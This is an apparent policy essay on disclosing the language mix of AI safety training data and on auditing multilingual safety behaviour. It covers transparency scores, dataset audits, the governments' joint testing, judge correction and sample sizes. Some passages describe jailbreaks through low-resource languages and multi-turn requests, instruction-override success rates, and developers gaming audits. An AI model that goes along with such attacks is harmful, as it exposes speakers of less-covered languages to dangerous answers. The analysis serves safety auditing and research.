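The Foundation Model Transparency Index calls for more disclosure than the EU does. Developers earn one point for each specific disclosure that meets the standard. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, mostly covers Claude 4. Anthropic earned three of the first 18 points, all of which concern data, for listing the ways it acquires data, naming its web crawler and telling users how it uses their chats.

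Several of the missing points concern post-training. Anthropic confirmed that its own teams and outside vendors produce human-written data, but it didn't name the main sources. The Index also scores developers on whether they disclose the instructions they give these workers and any country where at least a quarter of them live. Anthropic had published instructions in earlier research, but the scorers couldn't tell whether they were still in use. Outsiders therefore know less about the people who produced this data for Claude 4 than about the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI described in 2022 for InstructGPT.

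Anthropic disclosed nothing about languages to the Index, calling the information proprietary. Seven months later, it named seven languages in its EU summary for Opus 5 but gave no numbers. It thus disclosed slightly more when the law required it than when disclosure was voluntary.

To earn the point for languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1% of its text data, give each one's share to two significant figures, and explain how it identified them. This would be an improvement, but it would reveal little about post-training, because the shares cover all text and pretraining data would dominate them. The 1% threshold would also be too high for a separate post-training figure. The multilingual Aya data makes up a little over 4% of the SFT set for Olmo 3's reasoning model and covers dozens of languages, so most of them would fall well below the threshold.

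In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) says that California's disclosure law, AB 2013, and the EU's rule both require a summary of the composition of training data. Orr argues that such rules won't make companies accountable if the practices, standards and rationales behind their datasets stay hidden.

Olmo 3 shows why the rationale matters. Its developers published their mixing trials, so we know that in those trials they judged this data by its effect on English benchmarks. The 4% share alone could suggest that they had weighed the needs of people who don't write in English. A second developer could arrive at the same share by testing refusals in 60 languages, and would have much better grounds for its choice.

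The numbers are still useful despite Orr's point, because people can only question figures that have been published. A developer that reports that none of its safety prompts are in Bengali, for example, will have to explain why.

### Results instead of ingredients

A developer could reasonably argue that it should publish results by language and keep each language's share of its training data private. Most users care about how a model behaves rather than what is in its training data, and these shares predict behaviour poorly. In the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, for example, the same number of seed prompts helped far more in Arabic than in French.

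Anthropic hinted at this argument in its answer to Stanford CRFM. It withheld the language shares but pointed out that it publishes results on MMMLU, a multilingual test. MMMLU measures knowledge, and a model that answers more chemistry questions correctly in Yoruba won't necessarily give fewer harmful answers about poisons in that language. Its scores wouldn't reveal the gap in harmful answers that Akinode and colleagues found between English and African languages in Claude Haiku 4.5.

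Developers publish some safety results by language. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives them for seven languages, including French and Hindi, but all seven have plenty of digital text, so a lopsided mixture probably affects their speakers least.

An average over several languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose a developer tests a model on the same number of harmful requests in each of seven languages and reports that it handled 96% of them safely. The model could have handled 99.5% safely in six languages and only 75% in the seventh.

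Developers would also need to report over-refusal for each language. Otherwise, a model like the retrained Olmo in the MSafeTemp experiments would look like a clear success outside English, despite its many needless refusals.

Evaluation results can't fully replace figures for each language's share of the training data. If a model does badly in Amharic, the results don't show whether it had too few safety prompts or too little pretraining text in that language.

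### Would the reasons for secrecy apply to shares?

Competition is the clearest reason developers give for withholding details about their data. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it withholds the share of each language in its data "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". AI companies made the same argument before the EU had written its template, according to XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*.

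This is a strong reason not to publish the prompts and answers, since a competitor could immediately train on them. It is a weaker reason not to publish the share of data given to each task. The Olmo 3 team ran a separate trial for each category of data, and a rival that knew the best proportions could skip some of that work, but not all of it, because the best proportions depend on the model. For example, Meta's smaller models needed proportionally more safety data than its larger ones.

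The competitive argument for secrecy is much weaker for rounded figures on each language's share of the data. Competitors can already test how well a model handles Hindi by asking it questions in Hindi. A sudden increase in the Hindi share might reveal plans for the Indian market, but publishing the figures a few months late would mostly prevent that. OpenAI itself disclosed the English share of InstructGPT's data, although it had fewer serious competitors in 2022. If only one company published these figures, it might still be at a small disadvantage, which a rule that applied to every company would avoid.

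Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrets can't be a blanket excuse for withholding information, and that people need to know the overall composition of the data to exercise their rights. That seems right, but "composition" can mean anything from a list of five languages to a breakdown of every task and source. The case for secrecy gets stronger as the breakdown gets more detailed.

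Privacy is another possible objection, since many prompts come from real conversations that could expose people if published, even with their names removed. Reporting that 2% of the prompts are in Bengali would not identify anyone. For very rare languages, a developer could report "fewer than 100 examples" instead of an exact number. Tülu 2 had 71 examples in Bengali, and this less precise figure would still have been enough to warn Bengali speakers.

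Privacy matters more when developers count prompts by users' religion, education or race than by language. To report what share of its prompts came from Muslims or from people without a degree, a developer would have to ask users or guess from their chats. Even counting prompts in African American English comes close to guessing users' race. Such counting intrudes on users' privacy even if the developer publishes only a total. A developer could instead count the prompts that mention a group, which requires no guess about who wrote them. That would be enough to check whether a word such as "Jewish" appears mostly in requests the model learns to refuse.

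A developer might also worry about helping attackers, who could use a table showing 50,000 safety prompts in English and 12 in Zulu to choose which language to try. But attackers can easily find this out without the table, since Yong, Menghini and Bach needed little more than Google Translate to discover GPT-4's weakness in Zulu. A language's share of the data is also an unreliable guide for an attacker, because transfer varies so much between models and languages. The developer could publish broad bands, which would give away even less, and send the exact figures to a regulator.

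Publishing results is riskier than publishing shares of the training data, because an attacker who sees a 33% rate of harmful answers in Hausa knows which language to use. A developer could reasonably fix such a weakness before publishing it, as software companies do with security flaws, provided there is a deadline for publication. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the result private indefinitely, and Hausa speakers wouldn't know to be careful.

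Some developers may not know how much of their data is in each language. For example, outsiders were the ones who found the languages included by accident in Tülu 2's data. Large companies have little excuse for not knowing, because automatic language identification takes little compute, but it is less reliable for rare languages and for messages that mix two languages.

A developer would also have to choose what to count. If it trained a model on 900 English prompts 16 times each and 100 Swahili prompts once each, Swahili would make up 10% of the prompts but only 0.7% of the training. Both figures would be accurate, but a developer that wanted to look generous to Swahili speakers would publish the first.

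## How an outside audit could test the mixture's effects

A developer that can choose between two accurate figures will tend to publish the more flattering one, so someone outside the company has to check. An auditor can examine a model's training data or its behaviour. Even if the data audit finds no Hausa safety prompts in the mixture, the model could still be safe in Hausa because refusals carry over from English. If the behaviour audit finds that Hausa speakers get more harmful answers, the cause could be the mixture, the pretraining text or the system prompt. Testing the mixture's effects therefore requires both audits, and preferably a deliberate change to the mixture.

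### An audit of safety datasets in three languages

Outsiders can't see the post-training data of the leading commercial models, but they can examine the public datasets a developer might use. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They judged each language's part of a dataset, which they call a slice, separately. For each of the 25 slices, they recorded 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether native speakers reviewed it, how often annotators agreed and which harms it covers. They checked the answers against the dataset's paper and, where they could, against the released files.

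The form builds on two earlier proposals. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks creators to answer standard questions about how they collected a dataset and what it is for. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, do the same for language data and also describe the speakers and annotators. Creators usually write one such document for a whole collection, which can hide problems in one slice. For example, the hate-speech dataset XTREMESPEECH has a full data statement, but annotators of its Kenyan slice agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (0.13, where 1 is perfect).

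Hausa did worst on translation. Apart from 14 prompts by a single author, all the Hausa material on harms other than hate speech and abuse is machine-translated or model-written. The UbuntuGuard dataset used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili and scored the results automatically. Its conversations scored above 93 in both languages, but its policy documents scored 93.3 in Swahili and only 66.4 in Hausa. UbuntuGuard released the Hausa documents even though their score was below its threshold of 70.

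Only six of the 25 slices have a published figure for how well that language's annotators agreed. The two Hausa figures (0.66 and 0.75) are higher than any Swahili figure, so the language with the least data doesn't necessarily have the least reliable labels. At least one team had a good reason not to measure agreement, which was to spare a second annotator from reading abuse.

Access was also worst for Hausa. One repository's description lists 17,150 labelled tweets, but the repository contains none. Onuoha and colleagues include this dataset in their 20, although they write that they dropped it. Akinode and colleagues had released 300 of the 986 Hausa prompts their paper describes.

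The most worrying gap is in the kinds of harm covered. The datasets contain nothing on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili, and nothing on self-harm in Hausa even in translation. A developer relying on these datasets couldn't teach a model to recognise how a Hausa speaker hints at suicide, or test whether it does. But a language with more resources can still have less coverage of a particular harm. Swahili has original data on misinformation, from a project about an election, while French has none.

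One person graded each slice, and the team didn't measure how well its graders would agree. Many of the datasets are also labelled tweets for training hate-speech detectors, and these tweets are quite different from prompts paired with good answers. The audit therefore describes what a developer could download but doesn't show what any developer used.

### From thin data to weak behaviour

Onuoha and colleagues nevertheless connect these gaps to how commercial models behave. Recent models mostly withstand a single harmful request translated into an African language, but often fail when someone spreads the request over several turns. They argue that one would expect this weakness, because Hausa and Swahili have no multi-turn safety data by native writers. They call the link a correspondence, not a proven cause, since they don't know what developers train on.

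In Marx and Dunaiski's tests, multi-turn requests succeeded more often in English than in Swahili, although English has far more safety data of every kind. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a shortage of Swahili conversations can't be the main reason for a weakness that is at least as large in English.

The single-turn half of the argument is also doubtful. Most of the original Hausa and Swahili data consists of posts labeled for hate or abuse, while the translated requests that models now refuse cover many other harms, so those refusals more likely carried over from English or came from private data. Native Swahili conversations might still help, but finding out would require training the same model with and without them.

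### The governments' test in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in 2025. The tests covered ten languages, including English, Japanese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers checked the translations, and people and a judge model labelled the answers.

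People rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap was larger for some harms. When prompts tried to override the models' instructions, only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one model. English did worse than other languages on privacy.

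These figures don't measure either of the two error rates. An acceptable answer had to be both safe and relevant, and some of the prompts were harmless, so a single percentage combines harmful answers with irrelevant ones. In one French case, a model passed only because it failed to decode the question.

The judge model's judgments differed from people's on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). In the most common disagreement, the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

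Judges label refusals reliably in English, but the judge also missed Farsi refusals that started with an explanation, as they often do. It also accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who uses illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

Using the same prompts in every language made some differences easy to see. In 127 cases, an attempt to override the instructions worked in English or Korean but not both, with 98 working only in Korean and 29 only in English. If the language made no difference, the Korean and English counts would each usually fall between about 52 and 75.

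Vij and colleagues tested each language in a single run, and most languages had few annotators. The four people who reviewed the Korean answers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The institutes' later exercise, which tested agents, used two judge models, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

### Running an audit of behaviour

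A better audit would start with matched pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless one in similar words. The auditor would use the same pairs in every language or dialect, and would change only the group's name when comparing groups mentioned in the prompts. Without matching, a group can get more refusals just because more of the prompts about it are toxic. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* corrected for this difference, and some groups' refusal rates changed by up to about two percentage points. Prompts written from scratch about local harms are also valuable, but the auditor should report the results separately because these prompts have no English equivalent.

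Native speakers then review every prompt. Akinode and colleagues used machine translation, scored the results automatically to find likely errors, and had people correct the text. Reviewers also must decide whether a request is still harmful where its readers live. In the governments' exercise, a Canadian reviewer noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright of "The Waste Land" no longer made sense, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

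If people also talk to the model, the audit needs more than one tester per language. In Marx and Dunaiski's experiment, individual Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%.

The auditor sends each prompt several times, both through the API and through the consumer product, where the system prompt may change the answer. The auditor also records the language of each reply. When the governments tested Cantonese, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English.

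Repeated runs can't replace additional prompts. If an auditor sends 200 prompts four times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 answers provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

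People must also check the judge model in every language. Suppose the judge flags a share $p$ of the answers as harmful. It correctly flags a share $q_1$ of the harmful answers and correctly passes a share $q_0$ of the others. The true rate of harmful answers is then

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from answers that people have also labelled.

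The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in both English and Hausa. The judge catches 90% of those harmful answers in each language, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other answers in English and 2.5% in Hausa. The uncorrected rates would be 1.4% in English and 3.4% in Hausa, so the model would look more than twice as dangerous in Hausa.

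Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these errors carry over into the correction. Two people should therefore label each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements.

Finally, the auditor reports both error rates for every group, each with an interval that reflects the number of prompts.

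### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose the attack success rate is $p_1=1\%$ in English and $p_2=3\%$ in Swahili. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The usual formula for the number of prompts per language is

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The first factor is about 7.85 and the fraction is 97.5, so the auditor needs about 765 harmful prompts in each language. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

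| Failure rates to tell apart | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,315 |
| 1% and 3% | 765 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |

With 200 prompts in each language, an auditor could detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%, but would miss one between 1% and 3% about seven times in ten. At those lower rates, the auditor would expect two failures in English and six in Swahili, with 95% intervals of 0.3 to 3.6% and 1.4 to 6.4%. With 765 prompts, the expected counts are about 8 and 23, and the intervals narrow to 0.5 to 2.0% and 2.0 to 4.5%. Measuring needless refusals with the same precision requires a separate set of 765 harmless prompts.

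Matching prompts across languages can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that fails in English also fails in Swahili, about 390 matched prompts are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, matching doesn't reduce the number.

Testing more languages increases the number of prompts needed in each. An auditor who compares ten languages with English at the 5% level could have up to about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the number of prompts needed per language from 765 to about 1,300.

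### Testing the mixture itself

Even a precise measurement of the gap between English and Swahili doesn't identify its cause, so the auditor also needs to compare two versions of a model that differ only in the mixture. A developer could easily allow this when it next expands its safety data. Suppose it plans to add prompts in ten languages. The auditor picks five at random, and the developer adds those in the next update and the other five in the one after. The auditor measures both error rates in all ten languages before and after the first update.

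Any other changes in the update affect both groups of languages, and the lottery prevents the developer from starting with the easiest ones. There are 252 ways to choose five languages from ten, so if the new data had no effect, the chance that all five languages in the first group would improve more than every language in the second would be 1 in 252. The test would probably underestimate the value of the new data, because some of the benefit would carry over to the languages still waiting. Speakers of those languages would also wait longer for protection, though a developer that can't prepare ten languages at once has to put some of them last anyway.

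If the developer refuses, researchers can train a smaller open model on two mixtures. This is much easier to arrange, but the result may not hold for the commercial model, since the same data has had very different effects on different models.

### A one-page disclosure and who could check it

A developer could summarise its mixture and results on one page. The figures below are invented. Each error rate comes from 800 prompts, with a 95% interval in brackets. A real table would include every language the developer says it supports.

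| | Share of training examples | Different safety prompts | Main source | Prompts reviewed by native speakers | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80,000 | Users, paid writers | 60% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) | 2.0% (1.2–3.2) |
| Hindi | 3% | 4,000 | Paid writers | 100% | 2.0% (1.2–3.2) | 4.0% (2.8–5.6) |
| Swahili | 0.5% | 1,200 | Machine translation | 10% | 3.0% (2.0–4.4) | 5.0% (3.7–6.7) |
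| Hausa | 0.02% | Under 100 | Machine translation | None | 5.0% (3.7–6.7) | 9.0% (7.2–11.2) |
| *Short chats* | 70% | 82,000 | Users, paid writers | 63% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) | 2.0% (1.2–3.2) |
| *Long conversations* | 2% | 300 | Written by models | None | 9.0% (7.2–11.2) | 2.0% (1.2–3.2) |
| *Tool use* | 28% | 3,000 | Written by models | 5% | 5.0% (3.7–6.7) | 4.0% (2.8–5.6) |

The second column counts each prompt once, no matter how often training repeats it. A hospital that serves Hausa speakers could see from this table that the model needs extra safeguards. The hospital couldn't learn this from the summaries that EU law now requires. The table wouldn't prove that the missing prompts caused the failures.

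Anyone with access to the model could check the last two columns with their own prompts, without seeing the training data. The shares and counts are harder to check. One option is for a confidential auditor to inspect the data and publish only a verdict, much as accountants do.

Cryptography might let a regulator check the counts without reading any of the prompts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first publishes a kind of fingerprint of its dataset and weights, so that it can't swap them later without detection. An auditor then requests a calculation on the hidden data and gets a proof that the answer is correct. The calculation could be a count of the Hausa prompts. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) deals with this kind of claim, such as the proportion of people in a dataset who are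 women.

The regulator would also need to know that the developer trained on the data it committed to. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a fingerprint of the model and data at each training step, then reruns a random selection of steps to catch cheating. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. The leading models are much larger, and the practical version of the method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording software.

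*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove how well a hidden model performs on data that the auditor chooses. The proof doesn't cover the training data, so it can't confirm what share of that data is in each language.

Outsiders can sometimes recover training examples from a model itself. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open models readily repeat material from post-training. Extracting such material could expose a source that a developer left off its table. It wouldn't reliably show each source's share of the mixture, because a model may repeat some examples much more readily than others.

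None of these methods can confirm that the Hausa prompts are in good Hausa or that a native speaker reviewed them. Someone whom the developer trusts with the data still has to check the columns on sources and native review by reading a random sample and talking to the reviewers.

### Gaming, cost and the choice of groups

A developer could train on the audit's prompts and do well on them without improving much elsewhere. The auditor can make this harder by keeping most prompts secret, replacing them each round and using ordinary customer accounts. A developer could also prepare only for the languages it expects in the audit, so the auditor should choose some of the languages at random after the model's release. Reporting needless refusals discourages a developer from lowering its attack success rate by refusing nearly everything in a language such as Hausa.

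The main cost is labor. Suppose an audit uses 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts per language. At three minutes each, reviewing the prompts takes 80 hours. Having two people label every answer from one run, at two minutes per answer, adds about 107 hours. A judge model checked against their labels can label the other runs. Sixty languages would take about 11,000 hours, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person. A large developer could easily pay for that, but most university groups couldn't, especially if they had to repeat it for every new model.

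Payment from the developer can make an audit less independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on temporary resources. One of them tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that they don't control, would avoid this problem.

Adan and colleagues also examined how the governments divided the work in their exercises. Singapore led the multilingual one, ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the annotation guide, while Kenya annotated and analysed the Swahili answers. In the later exercise on agents, the Kenyan team wrote its own tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models, and the scoring followed a framework set elsewhere. Canada's role in the multilingual exercise was similar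 to Kenya's, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work. A team that can't run the tests itself can't easily repeat them when a new model comes out or follow up a failure that others consider minor.

An auditor can't test every group and has to choose which ones to include. Choosing languages by number of speakers covers the most people, but it leaves out small languages, where failures may be worst. Relying on existing benchmarks would miss unfair treatment of groups that their creators didn't think to include. A sensible selection would combine widely used languages and dialects, groups for which users have reported problems, and a random draw from the rest.

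For a small language, the auditor may find only a few reviewers and be limited to 200 prompts. The interval around the estimated failure rate would be wide, but the auditor would still detect a very high rate. Combining the results with those of ten other languages could hide it.
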